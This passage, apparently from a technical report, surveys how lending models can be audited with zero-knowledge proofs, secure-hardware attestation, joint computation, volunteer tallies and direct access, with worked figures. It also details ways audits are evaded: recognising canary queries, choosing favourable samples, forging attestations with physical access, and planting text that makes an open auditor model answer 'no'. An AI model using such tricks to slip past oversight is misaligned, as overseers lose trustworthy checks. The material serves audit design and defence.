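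Before these requests begin, the company sends the auditor a digest of its full table of answers. One version of the retrieval method lets the auditor verify that every response comes from the table used to compute that digest, so the company cannot change its answers during the audit.

The company doesn't have to change its model or how the model is run, and Godinot and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible. But only the canaries connect the audit answers to the public service. If the company recognises half of the canaries, the probability of detection in the example falls from 81 to 56 per cent. Because the company never commits to a model, it can also replace the audited one as soon as the audit ends.

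### One audit or continuous checking

An audit before release can stop an unfair model before it affects anyone. The audit's result can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because the applicants change.

Suppose a model approves 80 per cent of salaried applicants and 40 per cent of self-employed applicants, whatever their sex. When the regulator tests it, half of the women and half of the men are self-employed, so the model approves 60 per cent of each. The lender then advertises to women who run small businesses, and the share of female applicants who are self-employed rises to 70 per cent. The model now approves 52 per cent of women but still approves 60 per cent of men. Every decision still comes from the certified model, so proofs of inference would not reveal this gap, but an OATH audit would, because it counts the decisions on real applicants.

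OATH finds such a gap only after the lender has refused people. More frequent audits shorten the delay, but each covers fewer applicants, so the measured gap depends more on chance. With 200 women and 200 men a month, the gap for a model that treats both alike would exceed a five-point limit in about three months out of ten. The regulator could combine several months of data before drawing conclusions about the model, while still checking each month that the lender used the right one.

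Continuous checking also requires more from customers. With OATH, every applicant needs a signing key and software that checks the lender's signature and sends off the hash. With FlashProve, a customer downloads almost 19 megabytes and waits 17 seconds to check one reply. Few people would do either by hand, so they would need an app to do it for them. The app should come from the regulator or another independent source rather than the lender, because a dishonest lender could write one that skips the checks or sends false hashes.

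If each decision comes with a proof, only some customers need to check theirs, provided that the provider cannot predict which ones will. For example, a lender that expects journalists but not pensioners to check their proofs could use the certified model only for journalists. OATH avoids this by letting the regulator choose which decisions to check after the lender has answered everyone.

The two kinds of audit therefore work best together. The regulator can use fresh data to decide whether the lender may introduce a model, then audit the real decisions at regular intervals while the model is in use.

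### When the model changes

If even one weight changes, the old commitment no longer matches the model, so an updated model needs a new commitment and a new certificate. This strictness is necessary because changing a single weight, such as the cut-off for approval, can reverse thousands of decisions.

Finding fresh data for each new version of a model is harder than running the cryptography, because the commit-sample-prove order requires records that the lender has not seen. The cryptography is rarely the bottleneck. Preparing a commitment with FlashProve takes about 39 minutes per model and covers roughly 16 million requests, and OATH's first test takes less than three minutes for logistic regression.

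For a minor update, the lender could instead prove that the new model agrees with the old one. The regulator would draw fresh applications after the lender had committed to the new version. If the two models gave the same decision on about 1,400 applications from each group, the regulator could be 99.9 per cent confident, for each group, that they disagree on less than 0.5 per cent of applicants. The gap would then have changed by less than one percentage point. These changes can add up over several updates, so the lender would still need occasional full audits.

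The regulator also has to publish each certificate's start and end dates. Otherwise, a lender could return to an old model after the regulator had withdrawn its certificate, and applicants would still receive proofs that matched a once-certified commitment. Including the date and the commitment in every signed decision would prevent this.

Urgent repairs are harder to handle because a lender that discovers its certified model misreads a common type of application can either keep using the faulty model or switch to an unaudited one. The regulator should decide in advance how long a repaired model may run before its audit. OATH's signed records would let the regulator later examine the decisions made during that period.

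## What the auditor learns and whom each side must trust

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that a statement is true, but the statement itself can reveal a lot. The regulator always learns the limit and the verdict. A missing proof also counts as a verdict, because it means that either the model breaks the limit or the lender's software has failed.

The list of additions and multiplications in a proof is usually public too, and its length gives at least an upper limit on the model's size. Most designs reveal more. In ZkAudit, the provider publishes a separate commitment for every training example, so anyone can count them. In Confidential-DPproof, Shamsabadi and colleagues make the number of records and all the training settings public, because the auditor needs most of them to calculate *ε*. In an OATH audit, the regulator learns how many applicants belong to each group, which would show,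 for instance, that a lender had hardly any minority customers.

### How verdicts add up

Suppose a lender's gap on a fixed audit set is 0.0424, and the regulator can request a proof that the gap is within any limit it chooses. The regulator tries 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and the lender passes each time. The lender fails at 0.03125, so the gap lies between 0.03125 and 0.0625. The regulator then keeps testing the midpoint of the remaining range, halving the range with each audit. After ten audits, it knows that the gap is between 0.0420 and 0.0430. If the audit set contains 5,000 women and 5,000 men, the gap is always a multiple of 0.0002, so thirteen audits are enough to find it exactly.

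Many lenders could accept that. An auditor who also chooses the audit set can do more harm. Suppose the set contains only one man with excellent finances, whom any lender would approve, and one woman. The gap is 0 if the model approves her and 1 if it refuses her, so an audit at any limit below 1 reveals the model's decision about her. If the model were a single credit-score cut-off between 300 and 850, ten such audits would reveal the cut-off.

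The two sides can prevent this by agreeing in advance on the same limit for every audit, a minimum size for the audit set, and a maximum number of audits. The maximum has to cover all auditors together, because two regulators with different limits could compare their verdicts. In a system such as ZkAudit, where an auditor can ask for any function of the data and the weights, each request should also count toward the maximum. But a very low maximum would protect a dishonest lender from a regulator with good reason to look again. Fixing the limit does less damage to the audit and still protects the lender, since ten verdicts at the same limit reveal much less than ten at limits the regulator chooses.

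### The people in the audit set

In Luck and colleagues' protocol, the lender also receives the whole audit set, including any column for sex or race, because it has to run the predicate on those records. The people in the set may never have dealt with this lender, which could use their details for marketing or to train its next model. Generated records avoid this problem, but they may not resemble real applicants closely enough.

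Some institutions try to keep protected attributes from their model developers. A compliance team holds the attributes and tells the developers only the gap in approval rates between groups for each model they submit. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) shows that this arrangement can leak every protected attribute. To find out one person's sex, the developers submit two models that are identical except that only the second approves this person. If men's approval rate minus women's goes up from the first model to the second, the person is a man, and if it goes down, a woman. The two models are almost equally accurate, so neither looks suspicious.

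Repeating this for 10,000 people takes about 10,000 queries. When one group is small, the developers need far fewer because they can use compressed sensing, a technique for recovering data in which most entries are the same. The number of queries then grows in proportion to *k* × ln(*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of people and *k* is the size of the smaller group. For a minority of 200 among 10,000, this expression is about 780.

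Reporting only a verdict would slow the developers down but not stop them. They could adjust a model until its gap is exactly at the limit. If men have the higher approval rate, approving one more man would then change the verdict, while approving one more woman would not.

Both attacks require the developers to tailor the model to people they already know are in the test data. A lender cannot do this if it has to commit to its model before the auditor draws a new test set, though in that protocol the lender sees the attributes anyway.

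When a compliance team reuses its test data, Hamman and colleagues propose adding random noise to each reported gap so that the answers satisfy differential privacy. With 5,000 people in each group, moving one person to the other group changes the gap by at most about 0.0004, so a little noise is enough to hide the change. A simpler method sets the noise for the worst conceivable dataset, in which a group might have a single member who could change the gap by up to 1. Noise on that scale would obscure the result. Hamman and colleagues' method adapts the noise to the actual dataset, which helps much less when the smaller group has only 50 people.

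### Curious auditors and cheating auditors

Cryptographers call an auditor *honest-but-curious* if she follows the protocol but studies everything she sees, and *malicious* if she may break the rules. Suppose that in the game with the two coloured balls, the provider looks at the ball in the auditor's left hand to tell whether she has swapped them. An honest-but-curious auditor learns nothing about their colours, but a malicious one can slip in a third ball, also red or green, and learn its colour from the provider's answer.

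Luck and colleagues prove that their protocol keeps the model secret from an auditor who follows the protocol but tries to learn more. They note that the model also stays secret from an auditor who cheats if the proof system is secure against cheating, as non-interactive systems can be. But no proof system would reject the audit set with one man and one woman, so the provider must still insist on rules for the set.

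*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, a framework for fitting zero-knowledge proofs into a company's routine for building and running models. It assumes a curious auditor, on the grounds that auditors have no incentive to forge proofs. A lender worries instead that someone at the auditing firm might try to extract the model and sell it to a competitor.

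Franzese and colleagues designed OATH to keep the model and the applications secret even from a malicious regulator, and Melissaris and colleagues require the same of the proofs behind ZKBoost. Shamsabadi and colleagues state that even a malicious auditor using Confidential-DPproof learns nothing about the data or the model, but Luck and colleagues describe the auditor in that system as semi-honest, another word for curious. A provider who plans to use Confidential-DPproof should check which guarantee its proof software gives.

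An auditor could also try to influence the random noise in private training. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) includes a definition under which even an auditor with unlimited computing power must not learn the provider's secret input or change the distribution of the noise, though it may be able to make the protocol stop.

### An auditor who picks the sample

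An auditor can cheat to get the verdict it wants without any cryptographic skill. It could draw twenty random audit sets, try them on its own models that resemble the lender's, and send the least favourable set. With 5,000 women and 5,000 men, chance typically moves the measured gap by about one percentage point. The most extreme of twenty draws in the auditor's preferred direction is usually almost two points off, so a lender with a four-point gap could fail a five-point limit. The lender would have trouble proving that the auditor cheated, because every record in the set is real.

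Franzese and colleagues cite this risk and the cost of collecting data as reasons to let the lender choose the records for OATH's first test. The later audit of real applications catches a lender whose chosen records made its model look fairer than it is. AudiFair uses a joint coin toss instead, so neither side chooses the records.

### Setup, software and collusion

If a proof system needs public parameters made from secret random numbers, a regulator should never accept parameters that the lender generated alone. ZkAudit, the system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, can use parameters to which more than 75 parties contributed, only one of whom has to be honest. Even if each contributor independently had a 90 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance that all 75 were dishonest would be less than 1 in 2,000. The contributors would not be independent if they all ran the same faulty program.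 ZkAudit also has a version that does not need parameters made this way.

Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that a future quantum computer, if large enough, would break the mathematics behind the secret-setup proof systems they tested. Proofs built from hash functions should survive, but they are larger and take longer to check. For a one-off audit of a credit-risk model, Scaramuzza and colleagues accept the vulnerable proofs because the evidence matters for only five to ten years.

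An audit by zero-knowledge proof still requires trust, but in different things. ZKMLOps treats the proof software as trusted code and assumes that no one has tampered with the computer running it. If someone has planted a fault in the software, an auditor may accept a false proof. The provider relies on the same software to keep its secrets, and the zero-knowledge guarantee covers only the messages in the protocol. Someone who can measure how long the provider's computer takes, or how much power it draws, may still learn something about the model.

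Collusion between the auditor and the provider defeats most interactive systems. A regulator could give the lender the secret key Δ, which would let the lender forge any tag and so prove any statement. In OATH, the regulator could also pick a sample that misses the records the lender has altered. Applicants would see an ordinary certificate in both cases. Franzese and colleagues assume no such collusion and consider this reasonable because regulators and companies would face severe legal penalties. The argument is weaker for a private auditing firm that depends on the lender for its income.

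### Facts that only an outsider can confirm

A fairness proof is only as reliable as the labels it uses for sex, race and repayment. If the auditor supplies the labels, the provider has to trust the auditor. If they are part of the provider's secret data, the auditor will want proof that they are accurate, which is fundamentally difficult to provide.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies checks that depend on an outside source, such as a person's judgment or a laboratory test. In one example, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that she is fit to work at heights. Whether this is right depends on a physician's opinion of those records. The employer wants proof that the physician would agree, but the employee doesn't want her employer to see the records.

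Chiesa and colleagues proved that no zero-knowledge protocol can handle all checks of this kind, even if both sides may compute for much longer than the check itself takes. The idea of the proof is as follows:

1. A cheating prover makes up some medical records and pretends that the physician approved them. It then follows the honest protocol, using the invented answers.
2. Its messages are exactly those that an honest prover would send if the physician really had approved the records.
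3. The employer can detect the lie only by asking the physician about the same records.
4. To ask, the employer has to know what the records are, so any protocol that catches the cheat also reveals them.

The formal proof uses a source that gives independent random answers, so no one can guess one answer from others. Particular sources may be easier to handle. The result also covers debate, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

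One solution is for the physician to sign each opinion together with the records it concerns. The prover can then show in zero knowledge that it holds a valid signature on a favourable opinion. Chiesa and colleagues proved that this works for every such check, using only standard hash functions, and that the resulting proof is quick to verify. However, the physician sees the records, and both sides must trust her to sign only her real opinions and guard her signing key.

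In a lending audit, a civil registry could sign a record of each applicant's sex, but nobody could certify whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

### Letting the public check

When a proof convinces only the auditor, applicants cannot tell an honest certificate from one that a friendly auditor issued without any proof.

Publicly checkable proofs remove this dependence but usually take the provider longer to produce. In the comparison by Melissaris and colleagues, proving the training of a random forest took six times as long with the publicly checkable system. The times are still manageable for small models. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested a network with 7,800 weights, trained on German credit data, and each proof took 0.74 seconds to produce and 0.15 seconds to check. At that rate, a lender would need about two hours to produce proofs for 10,000 applications one by one.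 A member of the public would have to download about 200 megabytes and would need 25 minutes to check the proofs.

Checking the proof also raises a privacy problem, because the audit set is normally part of the statement and anyone checking it must see the records. A regulator can share 10,000 people's finances with one lender under a strict agreement, but it can hardly publish them. It could instead publish a signed commitment to the audit set, and the lender could prove its result for the committed records. The public would then have to trust the regulator again, this time about the data. In FairZK, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using only summary figures about each group, though this gives an upper bound on the gap instead of measuring it.

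*Fairness as a Service (FaaS)* (Toreini, Mehrnezhad and van Moorsel, 2023) replaces the single auditor with many volunteers, who query the company's system like ordinary customers. Each volunteer records whether they belong to the disadvantaged group, which decision they should have received, and which they received. These three yes-or-no answers have eight possible combinations. The volunteer encrypts their combination and publishes it with a zero-knowledge proof that it is one of the eight. A central service adds up the encrypted entries and announces the totals, which anyone can check.

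Producing a volunteer's main proof took 14 seconds on a laptop. Toreini and colleagues estimate that the central service would need about an hour and forty minutes to handle 1,000 volunteers. They also suggest splitting large audits into groups of about 20 with separate totals. That would weaken privacy, because if a group contained only one woman, the totals would reveal her answers to anyone who knew she was in it.

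The public no longer has to trust the service's arithmetic, but it still has to trust the volunteers and whoever selected them. The company must also be unable to recognise the volunteers. Toreini and colleagues expect ten colluding volunteers to make little difference in an audit with more than 100, which is too optimistic for the smaller audits. If 50 of 100 volunteers are women and ten of them falsely report that the company approved them, women's measured approval rate rises by 20 percentage points. With 500 women among 1,000 volunteers, ten false reports still raise the rate by two points.

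### Who appoints and pays the auditor

A lender that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Two auditing firms can run the same proof software correctly and reach different verdicts because one uses a smaller audit set or allows a wider margin.

Suppose a lender has a true gap between women and men of seven percentage points, the limit is five, and each auditor tests 1,000 women and 1,000 men. A single audit passes the lender by chance about 18 per cent of the time. If the lender hires ten firms and shows the regulator only the best result, it has an 87 per cent chance of obtaining a valid certificate. With 5,000 women and 5,000 men per audit, the chance of obtaining one from ten firms falls to about 20 per cent, which is still far too high.

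A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on all lenders. It could also require lenders to register each commitment before an audit begins, so that abandoned attempts remain visible. But the regulator may have its own reasons to be lenient, for example if giving a large bank a failing result would expose years of poor supervision.

The auditor must also be competent. Accountants who audit a company's books hold recognised qualifications, but Toreini and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that no comparable qualification existed for fairness in AI. An auditor without experience of lending might accept a careless definition of the applicant population, and the proof would then be valid for the wrong population. Cryptography also cannot make an auditor insist on a strict limit or make a regulator act when a lender fails.

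### Trust and disclosure in each system

All the systems require trust in the proof software and disclose the verdict, so the table omits both. In interactive systems, the public also has to trust the auditor not to collude with the provider.

| System | Who must be trusted for what | What is revealed to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Shamsabadi and colleagues (Confidential-PROFITT) | The provider, to commit to its real training data with honest group labels | Auditor: the bound on each split and an upper limit on the size of the computation |
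| Melissaris and colleagues (ZKBoost) | The provider, to commit to real training data | Auditor: the training procedure and the maximum size of the trees, but not their shape |
| Shamsabadi and colleagues (Confidential-DPproof) | The provider, not to copy or mix records before committing; whoever derived the formula for *ε* | Auditor: *ε*, the number of records and the training settings |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (ZkAudit) | The provider, for the data; in one version, at least one contributor to the setup | Public: the architecture, the number of training examples and the answer to each audit question |
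| South and colleagues | At least one contributor to the setup; whoever chose and labelled the audit examples | Public: the architecture, the audit examples and the result, plus every output in the simple version |
| Zhang and colleagues (FairZK) | Whoever supplied the summary figures about each group | Public: the architecture, the summary figures and the bound |
| Luck and colleagues (commit-sample-prove) | The auditor, to draw and label the records honestly and, with some proof systems, to follow the protocol | Provider: the whole audit set, including sensitive attributes |
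| Masserova and colleagues (AudiFair) | Whoever built the generator, to make its records realistic | Both sides: the generated records |
| Franzese and colleagues (OATH) | Applicants, to give true information; all parties, not to collude or invent applicants | Regulator: the number of applicants in each group and an upper limit on the model's size |
| Toreini and colleagues (FaaS) | Volunteers, to report honestly; the central service, to select them fairly | Public: how many volunteers gave each of the eight combinations of answers |
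| Scaramuzza and colleagues (ZKMLOps) | The setup contributors, where the proof system needs a setup; whoever runs the computer that produces the proofs | Auditor: hashes that identify the model and the approved inputs |

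## When to use secure hardware, joint computation or direct access instead

A zero-knowledge proof works well for a lender with a small model and a regulator with a precise question. It is less suited to other audits. Proving what a model with billions of weights did takes far more computation than running it. Most proof systems also assume that one party holds all the secrets, which isn't true if several banks train a model together. And an auditor who wants to look around and report anything that seems wrong can't write that task as a predicate.

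In such cases, the parties can use a processor that certifies which program it ran, compute the result jointly on hidden data, or let the auditor see the model under contract.

### How a chip attests to a program

Secure hardware runs a program in isolated, encrypted memory that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change. Uddin and colleagues call it the dominant way for industry to prove compliance without revealing data. A bank can run its tests on such a processor, and its examiner then relies on the chip maker instead of a mathematical proof.

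The processor holds a secret signing key, which the maker vouches for. It uses this key to produce an *attestation*, which Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write as

attestation = Sign(hash of the program, nonce)

The nonce is a random number that the auditor has just chosen, so the provider cannot reuse an old attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, build a full audit from this. For the lender, it would work as follows:

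1. The lender and the regulator agree on a program that runs a model on an audit set and calculates the gap in approval rates.
2. The chip loads the program and generates a pair of encryption keys. It signs the program's hash together with the public key, and the secret key never leaves the chip.
3. Both sides check the signature and the hash. The lender then encrypts its model with the public key, and the regulator encrypts the audit set.
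4. The program decrypts both, calculates the gap, and erases everything else.
5. The chip signs the result together with hashes of the model, the audit set and the program, and the parties publish this attestation.

The lender never sees the audit set, which it would receive in the commit-sample-prove protocol. The regulator can therefore use records it could not share with a lender, and can reuse them, although each verdict reveals a little about them.

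An attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is correct. If the program counts some women as men, the chip will still sign the incorrect gap. Both sides therefore have to read the code and check that it produces the attested hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence depends on an up-to-date list of approved hashes. If someone finds a flaw in the program but its hash stays on the list, a provider can keep using the flawed version.

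### What attested audits cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, on knowledge questions, summaries and toxic prompts. Their secure hardware had no graphics processor and little memory, so they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. This setup produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary graphics processor produced 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, so the attested audit cost about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from the lack of a graphics processor, since the secure hardware cost only about twice as much as the same kind of processor without protection.

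Compressing the model also weakens the audit. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full model. Schnabl and colleagues' method lets a provider attest that the compressed model came from the full one, test the compressed model and deploy the full one. That 7.5-point difference in accuracy is larger than a fairness limit of five percentage points, so a regulator enforcing such a limit should insist on testing the deployed model.

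Newer graphics processors have their own protected mode. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. Protection slowed a well-configured language model by 1 to 3 per cent and training on eight processors by 10 to 13 per cent. With standard software, the slowdown was 30 to 40 per cent. The arithmetic ran at full speed, and the extra time went into encrypting traffic between processors. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but even their worst figure is far smaller than FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times.

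Attestation can cover training too. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, fine-tuned the same Llama model on about 52,000 examples and attested which data they used and which model resulted. The run took 4.5 hours, and attestation added half a minute to the time on secure hardware. By comparison, zkLoRA takes minutes to prove a training step on a single text.

Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where the provider could swap records during training. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it, and combines the hashes in a way that gives the same result in any order. This takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record, which hardly matters in training but slows simpler jobs. For example, it increased the time to calculate statistics on a large collection of books from 5.5 hours to 9.6.

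Attestations can also form a chain. One shows that a model came from certain data, a second that the same model passed a test, and a third that it gave a particular answer. The model's hash links all three.

### An auditor in a box

Suppose the regulator wants to know whether the lender's developers chose postcodes as a substitute for race. The answer may be in thousands of internal messages that the lender won't show to anyone, and what to look for can't be defined as a list of additions and multiplications. A language model could read the messages inside secure hardware and report only its conclusion.

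*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes using a public model to check a company's private code against concerns that the user has written down. The user gets a "soft guarantee" that the code respects them. In the version known as an auditor in a box, the two sides write and sign a plan that lists the inputs, every question to the model, every piece of ordinary code, and the output. Secure hardware then runs the plan on encrypted data and releases only the agreed output. The model's weights are open, so each side can test beforehand how the model responds.

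If the output is a single yes or no, each run can reveal at most one bit through its answer, so a weekly check would reveal at most 52 bits a year, even if the model behaved badly. Longer answers need more care because, as Duddu and He show, a model can repeat or paraphrase its private inputs in response to cleverly worded questions. They trained their model to resist such questions and added a monitor that rewords suspicious answers, which lowered performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points. They chose secure hardware because running a language model under encryption takes hundreds of seconds per token.

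A dishonest lender can also run a copy of the open model on its own computers until it finds a sentence that makes the model answer "no", then plant that sentence in its messages. A secret model would be harder to fool, but the lender would have to trust a model it can't inspect. Such a model could, for instance, reveal that the lender uses a particular trade secret by raising a false alarm.

False accusations are a problem as well. If the model wrongly flags 2 per cent of compliant lenders, a regulator that checks 50 compliant lenders should expect one false accusation. The plan can let a lender appeal by submitting further evidence to the same box under rules that both sides signed. A public log of failed appeals would expose a lender that keeps trying small variations until one works. None of this helps if the lender leaves out incriminating messages, so the regulator must be able to check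 that the files are complete, for example by connecting the box directly to the lender's message archive.

### The chip maker and the room

Zero-knowledge proofs remain sound even if a dishonest lender owns the computer that produces them, but attestations do not. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment can forge attestations. The attack worked on a fully updated Intel machine, and the forgeries also let the researchers pass NVIDIA's check for work they had run without protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the researchers read encrypted data on AMD processors. It announces no fix, because AMD never claimed to protect against physical attacks.

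The machine used for an audit therefore must not be in the lender's building. The parties could use a cloud company that both trust, but the regulator would need evidence that the signing chip is on that company's premises. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check a machine's location or accept only listed processors.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers. That makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. Suppose there are three chips, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised. If the regulator accepts only a unanimous result, all three must be compromised to produce a false one, and the chance of that is about 1 in 8,000. The chance that at least one leaks the model is 14 per cent.

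Governments that regard each other as enemies could rely on commercial chips even less. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes that neither side will trust the other's chip makers, or believe that a company can resist its own government. The proposed system records hashes of the traffic in a data centre, then reruns random samples on isolated machines from different suppliers. Guards, cameras and inspections protect the equipment. All this physical work replaces trust in a chip, and a lender and a regulator in the same country would hardly need it.

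### Arc: auditing a model that several parties trained

Suppose three banks want to train a credit model on their combined records but may not show each other their records. With *secure multiparty computation*, they can split each number into three random shares and send one to each of three separate computers. In arithmetic modulo 101, an income of 42 could become 17, 60 and 66, which add up to 143, or 42 modulo 101. Any two of these shares reveal nothing about the income. Each computer can add its shares of different numbers by itself, but multiplication requires the computers to exchange messages, which makes training slow.

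An audit has to use the same data as the training did. If a refused applicant complains a year later, a bank might enter cleaner records than the ones it trained on. Arc, by Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, prevents this with receipts:

1. In training, each bank commits to its records. The computers sign these commitments together with one to the finished model, and the banks add their own signatures.
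2. With each decision, the applicant receives a receipt that extends the training receipt with commitments to her application and the answer.
3. To request an audit, she presents the receipt. The banks enter their records again, and whoever owns the model enters the model.
4. The computers check every input against the receipt. If one doesn't match, they name the party responsible. Otherwise, they calculate the agreed audit function.

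The function might show which bank's records influenced the decision most, which details of the application mattered, or whether a similar applicant would have got the same decision. The result itself can reveal something about a bank's data, so the parties agree in advance which functions to allow.

Recalculating a commitment inside a joint computation would take a great deal of time. Lycklama and colleagues instead treat a bank's data as the coefficients of a polynomial. For the numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

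*g*(*β*) = *x*₁*β* + *x*₂*β*² + … + *x*ₙ*β*ⁿ

The computers pick a random *β* and calculate *g*(*β*) from the shares, while the bank proves what value its committed data give. If the data are 3 and 5 and *β* is 2, the value is 26. If the bank changed the 5 to a 6, it would get 30. Two different lists of *n* numbers give the same value for at most *n* of the more than 10⁷⁵ possible choices of *β*. The bank also adds a random number to the result so that the result reveals nothing about the data.

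The table gives the time for one pass over the training data on a local network, and the extra time that the receipts add with Arc's method and with an ordinary hash.

| Model | Weights | Joint training | Added by Arc | Added by hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on census data | 3,000 | 2 minutes | 5 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Digit recogniser | 431,000 | 2 hours | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours |
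| Network for small photographs | 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours |
| Language model (BERT) | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days |

Producing Arc's receipts takes little computation, but the joint training they depend on takes a lot. The photograph network needs 40 passes, which take about 25 days. The pass for BERT covered only 2,500 texts, and Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated its time from a shorter run. These figures assume that the computers follow the protocol, and protecting against computers that deviate from it takes longer. For each later decision, the receipt is 720 bytes and takes from a few seconds to a few minutes to produce.

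The parties must trust the computers' operators not to pool their shares. Some protocols stay secure even if only one operator is honest, but the faster ones that Lycklama and colleagues timed need two honest operators out of three. So the banks should not use the same cloud company for all three computers.

### Fairness as a Service: adding up encrypted answers

Arc requires the cooperation of everyone who supplied data, while Fairness as a Service, the volunteer audit by Toreini and colleagues, can be run without the provider's cooperation.

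The encryption allows anyone to add up the volunteers' answers without reading them. Each of the eight combinations of answers has a code, and the codes are spaced so that their sum shows how often each combination occurred. With three volunteers, the codes are 1, 4, 16 and so on, each four times the previous one, so a sum of 18 can only mean that two volunteers had the first combination and one had the third. Every entry contains a random mask built from the other volunteers' keys. The masks hide the individual entries and cancel out when the service combines all the entries. If a volunteer drops out before sending an entry, the masks don't cancel and the group has to start again.

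The service finds the total by searching through the possible counts, of which there are about 900,000 for 20 volunteers but 26 billion for 100. Toreini and colleagues therefore suggest small groups. More detailed questionnaires also take much longer. With seven yes-or-no questions instead of three, each volunteer's proof took four and a half minutes to produce, and checking 1,000 of them would take about 20 hours.

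The published formula for the result mistakenly divides each group's approvals by the number of all volunteers instead of the size of the group. If 40 women and 60 men take part and the company approves half of each, the formula gives 20 per cent for women and 30 per cent for men. The totals include the size of each group, so anyone can do the division correctly.

This kind of audit is suited to a company that refuses to take part, but it says nothing about which model produced the answers.

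### Why some auditors need to look inside

All the methods so far check properties that someone has already specified. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more freedom to conduct a rigorous audit. An auditor who can see a model's weights and internal calculations can search directly for inputs that make it fail, instead of guessing at them. She can also train the model a little further to find out whether it has abilities that don't show in its ordinary answers. She can use documents, code and the company's own test results to decide where to look.

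Suppose an auditor at the lender notices that the model refuses almost everyone with employer code 999. The documentation shows that the code stands for a missing entry, and the data show that most of these applicants are women returning to work after having children. The overall gap in approval rates might still be below five points, so a proof that the gap is within the limit would be valid but would not reveal the problem.

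Direct access reveals the company's secrets to some people outside it. Casper and colleagues discuss safeguards such as letting auditors work with the model without copying it, having them work in secure rooms, and binding them by contract. These measures limit what an auditor can take away, but she will still remember some of what she saw. The public also has to trust her account of what she found, and her findings describe the model only as it was during the visit.

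Proofs suit narrow questions that the parties agree on once and ask many times, which is where direct access is weakest. A lender that retrains its model every month can't host a team of experts each time, but it can produce AudiFair's proof in under a minute. The answer doesn't depend on anyone's discretion, and the predicate is the same for every lender.

The two approaches can support each other. During a visit, the auditor can recompute the commitment from the lender's files to confirm that she is looking at the certified model. If she discovers the problem with code 999, the parties can add to the predicate a limit for applicants with missing entries, and the monthly proofs will cover it from then on. She still has to come back from time to time to look for problems that the predicate doesn't cover.

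### How practitioners combine the methods

In May 2026, the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together over 100 researchers and engineers to discuss such methods. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants expected useful audits to combine hardware, cryptography and physical measurement, because each fails in a different way.

Secure hardware was the closest to practical use, but the report considers it unsuitable for now for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The eight processors that Asad and Grunseid tested together hold about 1.5 terabytes. The report also recommends enclosures that prevent or at least record physical tampering. Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, which develops software for private audits, presented a way to test a model on questions that the developer is not allowed to see, for instance because they contain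 classified information. A zero-knowledge proof in which the developer runs the test would not allow that.

Rerunning a sample of a model's answers requires a complete log of questions and answers, and a way to make the model give exactly the same reply twice. Sensors that measure power consumption provide much less detailed information, such as whether a data centre is training a model or answering users. This can be an advantage between rivals, because power readings reveal few secrets.

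A provider of large models could combine some of these methods with moderate overhead by attesting every answer with secure hardware and, as in OATH, proving only a random sample afterwards. If it had forged attestations to hide a different model, it could not produce proofs for those answers.

The table shows which method suits which situation. "Small" means up to a few million weights, which covers most models that lenders use.

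| Is the question known in advance? | Model size | Which data are sensitive | How far the parties trust each other | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, exactly | Small | The provider's model and records | Hardly at all; the provider runs the computer | Zero-knowledge proof |
| Yes, exactly | Large, but fits on one protected machine | The model and the auditor's test questions | Both trust the chip maker and whoever houses the machine | Attested audit on secure hardware |
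| Yes, exactly | Large | The provider's model | The auditor suspects forged attestations | Secure hardware, with proofs or reruns of random answers |
| Yes, from an agreed list | Small | Records of several organisations | They don't trust one another, but trust enough of the computer operators not to collude | Joint computation with receipts (Arc) |
| Yes, about groups of customers | Any | The volunteers' own details | The provider refuses to take part | Encrypted tally (Fairness as a Service) |
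| Yes, but only in words | Any, if the evidence is in documents | Messages or code that no outsider may read | Both trust the hardware and the same open model | Auditor in a box |
| No | Any | Secrets that a few outsiders may see under contract | The provider trusts the auditor with its secrets, and the public trusts her report | Direct access |

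## Using a proof as evidence of legal compliance

As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have accepted a zero-knowledge proof as evidence that a model complies with the law. If a law limited the difference between women's and men's approval rates to five percentage points, a lender could prove that it met the limit for a given set of applicants. None of the main rules on lending and hiring in the EU, the United States or New York City sets such a limit. A proof can still establish facts that a regulator or court needs, but someone has to decide what they mean in law.

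### The rules in late 2026

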